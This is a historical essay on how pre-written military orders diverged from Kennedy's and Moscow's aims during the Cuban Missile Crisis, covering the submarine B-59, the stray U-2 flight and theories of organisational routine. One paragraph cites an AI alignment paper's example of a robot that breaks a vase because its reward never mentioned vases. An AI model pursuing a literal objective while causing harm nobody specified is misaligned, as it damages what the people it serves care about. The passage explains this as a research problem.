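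The second version is that the captains had written instructions not to fire without an order from Moscow. The published collections contain no such document, but some testimony supports this version. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) retells a story from the American naval veteran Peter Huchthausen about another of the four boats, B-130. While American destroyers were dropping charges around it, its captain, Nikolai Shumkov, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes, including the nuclear one. The officer responsible for the special weapon warned him that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters, and then reportedly fainted. Shumkov told his subordinates that he had never meant to fire, since the explosion would have destroyed their own boat; he had wanted to impress the political officer.

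The popular story that three officers aboard B-59 had to agree before it could fire, and that one of them refused, most likely comes from Vadim Orlov, who headed the boat's radio-intercept group. *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, published in 2002, says that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer, before deciding to surface. It mentions no vote and no rule that required one. Svetlana Savranskaya, the historian who translated the account, did say in 2022 that two other officers would have had to confirm an order from Savitsky. Without the written procedure, we cannot tell whether such a rule existed or whether Savitsky simply asked the men beside him.

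All three versions could be true. A written order may have reserved the decision to Moscow, an admiral may have added a spoken exception on the quayside, and arming the torpedo may have required several officers, whoever had authorised it. If so, a captain whose hull had been breached would have had only minutes to decide whether to rely on a spoken exception that his superior might later deny.

Another submarine, B-75, had more explicit instructions, according to Burr and Blanton, who relied on the Russian journalist Alexander Mozgovoi and on interviews. It sailed at the end of September with two nuclear torpedoes and instructions to defend Soviet transport ships with any weapons if the Americans attacked them. Read literally, that included the nuclear torpedoes. The navy called B-75 home after Kennedy announced the quarantine. Somebody had recognized that the instruction was far more dangerous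 once American warships were stopping Soviet vessels.

### The American signal

McNamara wanted Soviet submarines near the quarantine line to surface and identify themselves, and on 23 October he instructed the navy to signal to them. The navy sent its ships the procedure the next day. A ship or aircraft that found a submarine would drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals", and the submarine was then to surface on an easterly course. The signals were practice depth charges the size of hand grenades. McNamara had forbidden the use of live ammunition against Soviet vessels.

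He went through the procedure with the ExComm on the morning of the 24th, and Robert Kennedy noted that the president was most worried during those few minutes. The State Department sent the text to other governments, including the Soviet Foreign Ministry.

Many years later, the captains told interviewers that they had never received the message explaining the American signals. They had reasons to say so, but the message's route makes their claim easy to believe. Diplomats at the foreign ministry would have had to recognise its urgency and pass it to the navy, which would then have had to radio it to submarines that could seldom listen. American patrol aircraft had B-59 under observation by 26 October. A pursued submarine has good reason to stay deep, where its headquarters can't reach it, so the pursuit itself made a captain less likely to learn what the signals meant.

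Soviet captains might not have surfaced even if they had received the text and knew that five small explosions meant "come up". Glaeser notes that they had strict orders never to let anyone force them to the surface. Washington had written a rule for Soviet crews, who did not take its orders, and told the Soviet foreign ministry about it, then treated the rule as a shared code.

The signal also sounded different from inside the submarine. Orlov compared it to sitting in a metal barrel while somebody beat on it with a sledgehammer, and said that after some hours the Americans hit the boat with something stronger than grenades. He may have been right. John Peterson, who served on the destroyer *Beale*, told the 2002 Havana conference that his crew resented having only practice charges, so they packed hand grenades into cardboard tubes. The tubes kept the grenades from going off until the cardboard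 fell apart deep under water, close to the hull. If Peterson's account is accurate, the *Beale*'s sailors had quietly changed the signal that the president had worried about.

Other American officers were more cautious. On 30 October, when the quarantine was temporarily not in force, the USS *Speed* had contact with the submarine B-36 and reported that it had not tried the surfacing signals, because its officers regarded them as part of the quarantine. The destroyer *Charles P. Cecil* kept hunting B-36 until the submarine's batteries ran out and it surfaced on 31 October, three days after Khrushchev had agreed to remove the missiles.

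### Aboard B-59

By 27 October the crew of B-59, a submarine not designed for tropical water, were in a wretched state. Orlov remembered temperatures of 45 to 50°C in the compartments and up to 60°C in the engine room, with only emergency lighting and so much carbon dioxide in the air that men on duty fainted one after another. The batteries were nearly flat, and Savitsky could not reach the General Staff. The log books of the American destroyers *Beale* and *Cony* confirm the tracking of the submarine, the practice depth charges and its surfacing that evening.

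Three men have given the main accounts of what Savitsky did, and they do not describe the same event.

| | Orlov | Arkhipov | Ketov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in October 1962 | Head of the radio-intercept group on B-59 | Brigade chief of staff, aboard B-59 | Captain of another submarine, B-4 |
| When he gave his account | Interviews behind a 1995 article and a 2002 book | A talk in Moscow in 1997 | An interview in 2012 |
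| Where the crisis came | Inside the submerged boat | On the conning tower, after surfacing | On the conning tower, after surfacing |
| What Savitsky ordered | The nuclear torpedo made ready | Nothing; he might have ordered an emergency dive | An urgent dive, and the nuclear torpedo made ready |
| How far the order went | To the officer in charge of the torpedo | Not mentioned | Never reached that officer |

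In Orlov's version, the explosions made Savitsky furious. He summoned the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo and told him to prepare it, shouting that the war might already have started "up there" and that his crew would sink them all. Then he calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov gave Savitsky much of the credit, as did the first reports in English. One of these, *Book reveals harrowing moments in missile crisis* (Isachenkov, 2002), describes the captain controlling his own anger.

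The National Security Archive (2022), which published Arkhipov's talk in English, describes him as very unhappy that Mozgovoi had made the story public. He regarded such revelations as part of a campaign to defame the Soviet armed forces. In the talk, he mentioned nuclear weapons only when quoting Mozgovoi's headline, and he said nothing about his own part. He did describe the surfacing, saying that American aircraft flew twenty or thirty metres above the conning tower, blinded the men with searchlights and fired more than 300 shells, and that for a short time Savitsky could not understand what was happening. Arkhipov said the captain might have ordered an emergency dive on instinct, and that once the boat was under water nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at it or past it.

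That remark shows that the decision depended on what the officers could observe. From the tower, they could see that the tracer fire was going wide. Once they had dived, they would have had no way to find out whether the war had begun, and in a war the captain could certainly have used his weapons.

Ryurik Ketov gave a fuller account in a 2012 interview with Savranskaya. According to Ketov, Savitsky did call for the dive and the torpedo. Savitsky started down the ladder from the conning tower, but a signals officer and his equipment blocked his way. In those few seconds Arkhipov, still above, saw that the Americans were signalling and called the captain back, and the order went no further. B-59 signalled to the Americans to stop their provocations, and the danger passed.

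Each account has a weakness. Orlov was aboard but not on the tower, so he could not have seen what Arkhipov and Ketov describe. Arkhipov saw it but would not give a full account. Ketov was on a different submarine, so he must have heard the story from someone else or worked it out. Two men from B-59, the torpedo officer Anatoly Leonenko and the navigator Viktor Mikhailov, also say that Savitsky ordered the dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but neither witnessed the exchange on the tower.

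In 2002, when the story broke, Burr and Blanton reported that the other captains did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Ten years later one of them, Ketov, said that he had. The commanders had tried for nearly forty years to keep the affair quiet. Their draft report of December 1962, which Arkhipov probably wrote, contains long complaints about American aggression but no mention of any incident on B-59. Ketov's admission therefore counts for more than their earlier denial, because it contradicted the story they had agreed to tell. It is better evidence that Savitsky gave the order than of where he was standing when he gave it.

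There may have been both an outburst under water and a second panic later on the tower. This would reconcile the witnesses' accounts, but no witness describes two separate crises, and a man who had just surfaced to avoid a fight would have been unlikely to panic again.

American ships were still following B-59 on October 29, and the destroyer *Barry* did not report losing it until October 30. Accounts usually have the submarine slipping away with its batteries charged the day after it surfaced.

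The witness accounts and the American logs agree on the main facts. B-59 surfaced on the evening of 27 October with exhausted batteries, among American warships whose signals its officers did not understand. Its captain was close to losing his self-control, but the crew did not fire. Most of the witnesses say he called for the nuclear torpedo, and most say Arkhipov helped calm him.

Savitsky had no authority to fire under any version of the orders, because nobody had breached his submarine's hull, Moscow had sent him no order, and no war had begun. But he could check only the state of the hull for himself. A captain who may use a nuclear weapon in wartime has to know whether there is a war, and Savitsky was guessing. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that unreliable communications and failing equipment may have more than once led Soviet commanders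 to consider using the weapons.

Orlov himself thought an accident was more likely than a deliberate unauthorised shot, because the men were exhausted and the machinery was faulty, and Bouchard agreed. An accident could have had much the same result. American carriers nearby had nuclear depth charges aboard, and McNamara said thirty years later that no one should imagine American forces would have taken a nuclear attack without responding with nuclear weapons.

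The Russian records of Operation Kama, as the navy called the submarine deployment, were still closed in 2022. The written instructions to the captains would show whether they needed Moscow's order and how many officers had to take part in arming the torpedo. B-59's log might establish the sequence of explosions, surfacing and signals, and a statement from the officer in charge of the torpedo would show whether Savitsky's order reached him. Unless somebody wrote down the spoken guidance at the time, or repeated it at the debriefing in Moscow in January 1963, knowledge of it will still depend on the memories of a few old submariners.

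## Which American standing orders cut against Kennedy's aims?

The Soviet generals who shot down Major Anderson broke an order, but on the American side the danger came mostly from men who followed orders. Pilots flew missions scheduled before the crisis, and ground crews loaded the weapons that the alert level called for. Kennedy usually did not know what they were doing, though he did notice two rules in time to prevent an effect he did not want.

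### Routines that nobody cancelled

Captain Charles Maultsby took off in a U-2 from Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska at midnight on 27 October, four in the morning in Washington. He was to fly to the North Pole and back, collecting radioactive particles from Soviet nuclear tests. Both countries were still testing weapons in the atmosphere, and these sampling flights continued throughout October. According to the National Security Archive, neither the White House nor the highest levels of the Pentagon was paying attention to them. Halfway to the pole, the northern lights blinded Maultsby, and he had trouble fixing his position by the stars. Around noon Washington time, when he should have been landing, he crossed into Soviet airspace over the Chukotka peninsula.

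MiG fighters from two Soviet bases tried to shoot Maultsby down. The Strategic Air Command could follow the chase because it was intercepting Soviet air-defence communications. The eavesdropping was a closely guarded secret, and the secrecy rule kept the Command from telling the lost pilot where he was. Navigators instead told him to turn left until he saw Orion's Belt off his right wingtip, which put him on an easterly course towards Alaska. He had fuel for nine hours and forty minutes. HistoryNet reports that he shut down his engine at 1:28 p.m. Washington time. He then glided for almost an hour to an airstrip at Kotzebue, on Alaska's west coast.

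The air force sent two F-102 fighters to guide the U-2 pilot home and keep the MiGs out of American airspace. The fighters came from Galena, where the squadron had gone to DEFCON 3 earlier that week. DEFCON (defence condition) is the American scale of military readiness, which runs from 5 in peacetime to 1 for general war. According to ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*, the change to DEFCON 3 meant replacing the fighters' conventional weapons with nuclear-tipped Falcon missiles. The pilots sent to escort the U-2 were therefore carrying nuclear weapons intended for use against a fleet of Soviet bombers.

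Officially, only the president could decide to fire a nuclear weapon, except that Eisenhower had authorized air-defence forces in 1956 to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. A few MiGs chasing a U-2 hardly fitted that description, though a commander in Alaska might have taken them that day for the start of a larger attack. In practice, each F-102 pilot could decide for himself, because he was alone in the cockpit and, according to Dobbs's history of the crisis, could fire his nuclear missile by pushing a few buttons. The pilots on both sides stayed calm and nobody fired.

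Nobody had disobeyed an order. The sampling schedule and the arming rule each made sense to the people responsible for it, and neither was especially dangerous alone. Together they sent nuclear-armed F-102s towards Soviet fighters before leaders in Washington had heard about the incident. At 1:41 p.m., more than an hour and a half after the U-2 had entered Soviet airspace, McNamara learned that it was missing. He telephoned Kennedy four minutes later, when Maultsby was already gliding home. Kennedy would have had almost no time to give the F-102 pilots special instructions.

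Kennedy said, "There is always some sonofabitch who doesn't get the word." Glaeser objects that the fault lay in the institutional arrangement of prescheduled flights, and he seems to be right, since nobody had sent word to stop them. Even Maultsby's commander, Colonel John Des Portes, did not know about the mission until headquarters called to ask why he had a plane over Russia. McNamara then had to recall a second U-2, which had followed Maultsby on another sampling flight to the pole, before cancelling all such missions.

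Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst who advised the Pentagon at the time, later speculated that air force officers had deliberately left the flight on the schedule to provoke a war. Des Portes's ignorance makes an oversight more likely. The day after the flight, Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the aircraft for a nuclear bomber. The official history of Maultsby's unit nevertheless describes the flight as "100 per cent successful", and he did collect samples and bring them back as ordered.

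The day before, Vandenberg Air Force Base in California had launched an Atlas intercontinental missile over the Pacific in a test scheduled before the crisis. DeLanzo writes in *Managing the Next Great Power Crisis* that the base did not contact the Pentagon first. He gives no source, but no known order required the base to ask or told it to stop testing. The launch seems to have been another routine that continued because nobody thought to cancel it. According to the Air Force Historical Support Division's *1962 Cuban Missile Crisis*, the Strategic Air Command had put all its available intercontinental missiles on alert, so from a distance a test launch might have looked like the start of a war. The danger was probably smaller than it would be today, because the Soviet Union did not yet have satellites that could detect a launch.

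### General Power's message

General Thomas Power, who headed the Strategic Air Command, caused a different kind of trouble when his forces went to DEFCON 2 on 24 October. He addressed his commanders by voice in an uncoded message that anyone listening in Moscow could have understood. He told them that the command was in an advanced state of readiness and that he expected calm judgement.

DeLanzo goes further, claiming that Power raised the alert level without telling the president or anyone on the national security staff. That is hard to reconcile with Bouchard's account, in which the Joint Chiefs controlled the alert directly and the White House followed it closely. The alert itself was therefore authorised. Power appears to have decided on his own to speak openly, but no known order forbade it, so he was using his discretion, not disobeying orders.

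It is less clear whether the message went against Kennedy's aims. Bouchard counts the Strategic Air Command's alert among the main signals of American resolve to Khrushchev, and a message that Soviet listeners could understand strengthened that signal. But Kennedy had not chosen to send the message or decided what it would say, and with nearly sixty nuclear-armed bombers in the air, he had good reason to want control over both decisions. Power's wording was fairly restrained, but a more excitable general could have used the same freedom to say something much worse.

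### McNamara, Anderson and the quarantine

The best-known American story about standing orders in the crisis is a quarrel between McNamara and Admiral Anderson. In the version that the journalist Elie Abel and the political scientist Graham Allison popularized, McNamara went to Flag Plot, the navy's operations room in the Pentagon, and asked what the navy would do when the first Soviet ship reached the blockade line. Anderson held up the *Manual of Naval Regulations* and said it was all in there. McNamara answered that he didn't care what John Paul Jones, the navy's hero of the War of Independence, would have done. Anderson finally suggested that McNamara go back to his office and let the navy run the blockade.

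Allison used the story to support a general theory that large organisations follow their own routines whatever a president wants. If he was right, the quarantine would be the clearest American example of standing procedures defeating a leader's intent.

Bouchard, a naval officer, thinks the scene with the manual is nonsense. The navy's regulations had no guidance on blockades. Anderson must have been trying to show McNamara a different book, *Law of Naval Warfare*. The quarantine orders adopted that book's procedures for stopping and searching ships, but the navy had put more stress on caution and removed a subsection that applied only in wartime. Kennedy and McNamara had reviewed the orders before the quarantine began. In Bouchard's view, Anderson and McNamara quarrelled mainly because each thought the other was treating him with contempt.

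Even the date and place are uncertain. Bouchard gives both 23 and 24 October in the same footnote. In *The Secretary and CNO on 23–24 October 1962*, Manthorpe (2013) describes events on those two days that damaged the relationship between the two men, and places them in the Intelligence Plot, a separate office beside Flag Plot.

Allison also made the more serious charge that the navy resisted an order from Kennedy to move the blockade line closer to Cuba. Robert Kennedy wrote in his memoir that the president gave such an order on the evening of 23 October, and that it moved the line from 800 nautical miles to 500. Bouchard shows from naval records that the line was at 500 miles when the quarantine took effect and stayed there until 30 October. The navy wanted its ships out of range of Cuban aircraft. It could not have secretly ignored an order to move them, because the president followed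 their positions on charts in the White House and McNamara went to Flag Plot every day.

Bouchard thinks Kennedy probably asked McNamara to delay the first boardings, and that Kennedy suggested moving the line as one way to do it. Until then, American captains had been free to stop Soviet ships well beyond the line. McNamara and Anderson apparently agreed that the navy could still meet and follow ships out there, but would not board them until they reached the 500-mile mark. This would give Khrushchev more time and let the navy stay out of range of Cuban aircraft. If this reconstruction is correct, the navy did what Kennedy wanted without following his suggestion literally. But the reconstruction depends partly on Anderson's recollections, and he had an obvious interest in denying that he had disobeyed.

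The president's orders went down the chain of command, although Allison also claimed that political leaders repeatedly gave orders directly to local commanders. Bouchard asked about three dozen officers who had commanded ships in the crisis, and none remembered hearing Kennedy or McNamara on the radio.

The first boardings were to follow a plan Kennedy had approved, with a list of ships and a starting time of ten on the morning of 24 October. The aircraft carrier *Essex* was to stop the Soviet freighter *Gagarin*, and the cruiser *Newport News* was to intercept the *Poltava*, which the Americans suspected of carrying missiles. At about ten, the ExComm heard that Soviet ships appeared to have stopped. Kennedy ordered the navy not to board any of them for at least an hour while officials found out more. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *25 Years After Blink* (1987), Kennedy made every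 boarding decision himself, but that is true only of the period after midday on 24 October.

His order might not have arrived in time if the ships had been close. The director of Flag Plot remembered the most urgent messages taking up to 48 hours. The admiral aboard the *Essex* had never received the previous day's order to join the blockade force, and the carrier could take up its assignment only because he had already moved it on his own initiative. The suspected arms carriers had turned back around noon on 23 October, so there were none to board.

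Kennedy decided which ships to stop, but left the captains to decide how. When two destroyers boarded the Lebanese freighter *Marucla* on 26 October, one of their captains received no instructions from above on how to do it, although officers in Washington were listening on the radio. Under the written rules, captains had to use minimum force and, if they had to fire, aim for parts such as the rudder. But if a boarding party met organised resistance, the rules stated that "the ship will be destroyed". That instruction could have caused the sort of battle Kennedy was trying to avoid. The navy had not imposed the plan on him, though, as he had reviewed and approved it.

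The navy's self-defence rules are a better example of a standing order that might have worked against Kennedy. Since 1958 they had allowed a captain to fire first if an attack seemed imminent. This mattered more in 1962 because Cuba had just received Komar boats, small Soviet-built craft with anti-ship missiles. On 1 November, four days after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw his missiles, the American commander at Key West gave his ships permission to "immediately engage and destroy" any Komar that made a hostile approach. Bouchard could not establish whether Kennedy had personally approved firing first at these boats. The navy did not need his approval, and he would have had to withdraw the authority explicitly to prevent its use.

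Commanders interpreted that authority differently. Vice Admiral John Hayward, who led the carrier *Enterprise*'s group, told Bouchard that he would have fired on any Cuban plane approaching his ships and had instructed his men not to wait for permission. Captain Donald Lassell, whose ships patrolled the Florida Strait, told his crews to return fire but to clear any other action with him first. Both men were writing a quarter of a century later, but their accounts suggest that the response to an approaching Cuban aircraft might have depended heavily on whose ships it came near.

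A higher alert level changed what aircraft carried at sea, as it did in Alaska. American anti-submarine planes flew with live homing torpedoes. Naval commanders could order this on their own authority, and Bouchard did not know whether Kennedy was aware of it. The White House also did not try to direct the submarine hunts as they happened, although they brought American and Soviet forces closer together than anything else the navy did. Kennedy was worried about incidents, and he would probably have paid the hunts more attention if he had known that the Soviet submarines carried nuclear torpedoes.

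Bouchard's evidence refutes much of Allison's account, but Bouchard may underrate the importance of Anderson's quarrel with McNamara. The two men disagreed about whether a civilian could step in and change how the navy carried out its orders. Anderson said in his oral history that he had wanted "a firm impediment" to direct civilian control of naval forces, and was determined to prevent any intrusion by McNamara. No evidence shows that Anderson's resistance led him to disobey Kennedy, but it could have slowed any change Kennedy needed to make quickly.

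### Nuclear authority inherited from Eisenhower

Kennedy knew about some of the most dangerous standing orders and left them in force. Eisenhower's 1959 instructions still allowed a few senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach the president. The National Security Archive calls this authority one of the Cold War's deepest secrets.

Admiral Dennison, one of these commanders, was also responsible for the quarantine and would have commanded any invasion of Cuba. If a Soviet submarine had fired its nuclear torpedo at an American carrier group, he would have had to decide whether this was the kind of major assault the instructions covered and to try to reach Kennedy.

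Dennison could probably have reached the White House. A secure telephone line connected it with his headquarters in Norfolk, and the worst delays affected radio messages to ships. A commander could not claim the authority simply because the radio circuits were crowded. The instructions were most likely to come into effect if a nuclear strike had destroyed Washington or cut its communications. Dennison might then have been unable to find out whether the government wanted to retaliate, limit the war or stop fighting.

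Orders to use nuclear weapons could also have gone out by mistake. Glaeser repeats a story of a mistaken Okinawa launch order, but no document corroborates it.

### The order to the Jupiter crews

Kennedy was less willing to rely on existing instructions for the Jupiters, the American medium-range missiles in Europe. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, the United States had sent thirty to Italy and fifteen to Turkey. On 22 October, the day of his television speech, Kennedy worried that the Soviet Union might retaliate against these missiles if American forces attacked Cuba. The missile crews might then fire, thinking that a general war had begun.

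The White House tape of that day's discussion shows that Kennedy wanted a new order telling the crews not to fire without his authorisation, even if they came under attack. Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, reported that the Joint Chiefs objected because they thought a new order would cast doubt on their standing instructions, which already required the president's approval. But Nitze also mentioned that a Soviet nuclear attack on NATO called for immediate execution of the "EDP". Kennedy had to ask what that was, and Nitze explained that it was the European defence plan, which meant nuclear war.

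Kennedy replied that this was why he wanted the new order. The officers in Turkey and Italy did not know what he knew about Cuba, so they would not realise that an attack on them might be a limited reprisal. "I don't think we ought to accept the Chiefs' word on that one, Paul," he said. The Joint Chiefs then told the American commander in Europe that nobody was to fire the Jupiters without specific authorisation from the president. If anyone tried, the Americans guarding the warheads were to destroy the weapons or make them unusable.

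The Chiefs may have been correct about what the existing instructions said. But a rule requiring presidential approval is less reassuring when another plan calls for immediate action and a few senior commanders hold advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Kennedy also saw that he was about to make a limited attack on the missiles more likely, and that the crews would have to interpret such an attack without knowing the reason for it. The new order gave them instructions they could follow even if they misunderstood the attack.

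Nobody can show that the crews would have fired without it. The exchange does show that, to intervene, Kennedy had to think of the Jupiters, ask about their orders and keep asking after the military told him there was no problem. He had time because the discussion took place before the speech and no attack was under way. He could also still reach the commander in Europe through normal channels. None of this was true of Maultsby's flight, which Kennedy did not hear about until it was nearly over.

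Another well-known story about the Jupiters is probably false. Robert Kennedy wrote that the president had ordered their removal from Turkey before the crisis, and many accounts have treated their continued presence as evidence that officials ignored him. Bouchard points out that the August 1962 document only directed officials to study the matter, not to remove the missiles.

### The reprisal that Kennedy held back

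The planned reprisal for the loss of a U-2 over Cuba was much better known in the White House. Kennedy had approved it on 23 October, for use if there was clear evidence of hostile action, and the air force had an option called "Fire Hose" for such strikes.

The plan left the final decision to Kennedy. McNamara could make it only if Kennedy was unavailable and the evidence of hostile Cuban action was very clear. Bouchard therefore describes the policy as effectively an order not to return fire without approval from the top, and as the most restrictive rule of engagement in the crisis. The policy also specified who would decide in the commander's absence and under what conditions, which Pliyev's orders apparently did not.

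The policy did not quite fit what happened on 27 October. It referred to Cuban action, but Kennedy's advisers believed that a Soviet crew had fired. Khrushchev had also made two offers to settle the crisis since Kennedy approved the policy, and Kennedy was preparing his reply. The likely consequences of an immediate reprisal had therefore changed in those four days.

The transcript of that day's ExComm meetings shows that Kennedy understood the military plans in detail, including how many missions a larger air attack would require. News of the shootdown reached the meeting several hours after it happened, and Cuban gunners had fired on low-flying reconnaissance planes the same day. The conditions for a reprisal had been met, but Kennedy waited to give Khrushchev a chance to answer his latest proposal, although he and McNamara knew that more pilots might die because of the delay. Bouchard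 thinks Kennedy would probably have ordered limited strikes if the answer had been unsatisfactory and the shooting had continued.

It was easier for Kennedy to hold back the reprisal because the attack could not begin without an order. He did not have to recall aircraft already on their way, and a lost message would have delayed the attack rather than started it. This made the policy far safer than one that told commanders to strike automatically unless the president stopped them. Kennedy still had to resist his own earlier plan when several of his advisers thought the case for carrying it out was strong.

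Kennedy treated the plans for invading Cuba in much the same way. The military could have carried out its plan in phases, stopping before the assault. Kennedy refused to put even the early phases into effect and approved individual preparations instead. Bouchard believes Kennedy feared that the plan, once under way, would be hard to stop, as Europe's mobilisation plans had been in 1914.

By approving the steps separately, Kennedy avoided committing himself to a plan he might not be able to stop. But the Joint Chiefs then had to send long new instructions for each step, whereas commanders who already had the plan would have understood a short message telling them to begin it. Bouchard blames these long messages for much of the overload on American military communications, including the delays that could have kept an urgent order from reaching a ship. Kennedy's approach therefore made it harder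 to get a message through if he needed to stop something else.

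## Why do orders written in advance diverge from what leaders want?

Carelessness caused some of what went wrong in October 1962. Somebody could have cancelled the sampling flights, and Pliyev could have named a deputy. But several scholars have argued that careful people would have had problems too. They disagree about why, and their explanations fit different events.

### No instruction can list every situation

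Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it leaves open what the parties must do in some situations. Nearly all contracts are incomplete. The parties cannot foresee everything, and some of what they do foresee is not worth the effort of writing down. Other conditions are useless in a contract because nobody could later prove whether they held.

Orders have the same limits as contracts. For example, a rule may let a captain fire if an attack seems imminent. Its writer cannot describe every way a boat might approach, and whether an attack is imminent depends partly on what another captain intends. Economists such as Oliver Hart therefore ask who has the right to decide when a contract does not cover a situation. In armed forces, that right belongs either to the commander on the spot or to a superior he may be unable to reach.

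The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield applied this idea to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), where they compared specifying a goal for an AI system to drafting a contract. They borrowed the example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room, which knocks over a vase in its path because its designers never mentioned vases. A human worker with the same instructions would walk round the vase, because law, custom and common sense supply the terms his contract leaves out, but the robot has only its reward to guide it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that designers should not expect to write a complete specification, and should try to build systems that can fill the gaps as people do.

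Incompleteness explains silent orders better than outdated ones. Maultsby's orders to fly to the North Pole had no obvious gap. They specified exactly what he should do, but Kennedy no longer wanted him to do it. A lawyer might call the orders incomplete because they left out a fact their author would have cared about, that the president was trying not to alarm Moscow. But every order is incomplete in that sense, including the thousands that did no harm that week. Incompleteness also doesn't explain why nobody changed the schedule.

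### Organisations run on routines

Graham Allison's explanation, in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), was that large organisations mostly do today what they did yesterday. In his "organizational process" model, hundreds of people can act together only if each knows his part beforehand, so a leader can choose among existing plans but can't write a new one during a crisis. In 1914, Allison noted, the Tsar could order full mobilisation or none, because his army had no plan for anything in between.

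On this view, an order departs from the leader's intent because an organisation prepared it for a standard situation, and the leader faces a different one. Allison's example from 1962 is the "surgical" air strike, which Kennedy's advisers hoped could destroy the missiles and little else. The air force, which had contingency plans for dealing with Castro, proposed a much larger attack that included airports and storage depots. Its planners dismissed anything smaller because they had classified the missiles as "mobile". In the second week of the crisis, civilian experts found that moving and reassembling the missiles would take six days.

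Bouchard's naval records undermined much of what Allison wrote about the quarantine. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, criticised his logic. They accepted that officials often follow simple rules but denied that this makes their behaviour simple and predictable. One of their examples is a rule that turns a number x into 3.7 × x × (1 − x) and is then applied to each new result. Starting from 0.4, it gives 0.888, 0.368, 0.861 and 0.444, and the results continue to look random although nothing in the rule is. A large organisation also has so many rules that several may apply at once, and the conditions for applying them are often vague. Even someone who knows all the rules may therefore be unable to tell which one officials will follow.

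If Bendor and Hammond are right, Kennedy could have read every standing order in force and still not have known what his forces would do. This is more worrying than Allison's conclusion that organisations are rigid, because a leader can plan around a rigid organisation.

Bendor and Hammond also thought Allison had been unfair to routines. He compared organisations with a perfectly rational decision-maker, so their procedures looked like obstacles. Herbert Simon, whose work Allison drew on, started from people with limited attention and saw routines as a way for them to accomplish more than they could alone. Bendor and Hammond asked how well the United States could have run the blockade if it had needed to invent every procedure on the spot. It would surely have done badly. Even Kennedy's practice of approving invasion preparations one at a time overloaded the navy's communications.

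The political scientist David Welch published another critique in 1992, which Hoyt (2000) lists with Bendor and Hammond's among the high-profile attacks on Allison's approach. Welch argued that routines constrain leaders less than Allison had supposed and that leaders can often override them. Kennedy's order to the Jupiter crews supports Welch. The sampling flights support Allison, but only because nobody senior was paying attention to them, so his theory seems to work best for orders that leaders aren't thinking about.

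### Safe rules that combine badly

The political scientist Scott Sagan was more interested in how separate procedures interact. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he applied the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to American nuclear forces. Perrow held that serious accidents will eventually happen in a system if its parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw and events follow one another too fast for people to step in. Sagan argued that nuclear forces on alert fit this description, and he found a long series of close calls in their records.

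On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm sound as the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights and stopped them.

The alarm was itself a safety measure, which is why Sagan distrusted the usual remedy of adding backups. In favor of backups, Bendor and Hammond point out that if n teams work independently and each has a probability p of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If three teams each have an even chance, at least one will succeed seven times out of eight. Sagan objected that safety devices are often not independent. They add parts that can fail, may hide faults elsewhere, and can tempt people to take more risks.

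None of Sagan's close calls ended in an unintended nuclear explosion. Scholars who believe that well-run organisations can handle dangerous technology almost without accidents may count Volk Field as a success, because an officer stopped the aircraft. Perrow's theory is also hard to refute, because it predicts an accident but not when it will happen. But an organisation that depends on an officer reaching the runway in time has little margin for error, and Sagan found that officials often had reasons to play such incidents down instead of learning from them.

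Sagan's earlier article, *Rules of Engagement* (1991), deals with the wording of individual rules. A local commander may start a fight that his government does not want if a rule is too permissive, or wait too long and lose his ship if it is too strict. Correcting one error makes the other more likely, so no wording is safe in all circumstances. But what happens depends only partly on wording, since Hayward and Lassell gave their crews very different instructions under the same self-defence rules.

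### Encounters that come loose from politics

In Bouchard's own theory, governments in a crisis deal with each other through letters and speeches, while their ships and aircraft react to each other within minutes. If leaders have delegated control and the forces stay close together, the encounter at sea can develop separately from the negotiations. Bouchard called this "stratified interaction". The hunt for B-36 continued after the settlement because the destroyer's captain was responding to a submarine rather than to anything the two leaders had written.

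Bouchard compared the Cuban crisis with the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 and the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. He found that political leaders did lose control of military encounters, but these seldom grew into wider fighting, largely because commanders were cautious and their orders reflected the government's aims reasonably well. A ship's commander can therefore still do what leaders want when they no longer control the ship directly.

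This is reassuring, but Bouchard relied mainly on American records and memories, so he could judge the caution of American captains much better than that of the men they were chasing. He finished his study in 1988, years before anyone from B-59 publicly described what had happened aboard. Four crises are also a small sample for judging the risk of a rare disaster.

### What deployment does to soldiers

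Economists usually describe delegation as a relationship between a principal and an agent who has his own aims and knows things the principal does not. The principal tries to control the agent through supervision, rewards and penalties. Glaeser thinks this model is too simple for an army in a crisis because institutions can disagree about who the principal is. His account of deployment suggests a second reason, that the agent changes.

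People act on their understanding of a situation, and Glaeser argues that an understanding loses its force unless something keeps confirming it. Confirmation may come from people in authority, from the success of earlier actions, or from a fit with other beliefs. In barracks, it comes mostly through the official chain of command, and soldiers think about regulations and promotion. In the field, they are frightened, hear more from the officer beside them than from headquarters, and can see for themselves what works. They start to care more about surviving and about getting the job done as their unit understands it, so an order may mean something different to them even though its text has not changed.

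Glaeser also doubts that leaders can quickly change what forces do by rewriting their plans. Kennedy and McNamara had pressed for a nuclear war plan with more steps short of all-out attack. According to historians' reconstructions, the plan in force in the autumn of 1962 still included 3,500 weapons, down from more than 4,000 in the previous one. The crews had trained for a single massive strike, and Glaeser sees little reason to think they would have fought very differently under the new plan. He objects to calling such failures accidents, because the word makes a predictable effect of military institutions sound like bad luck.

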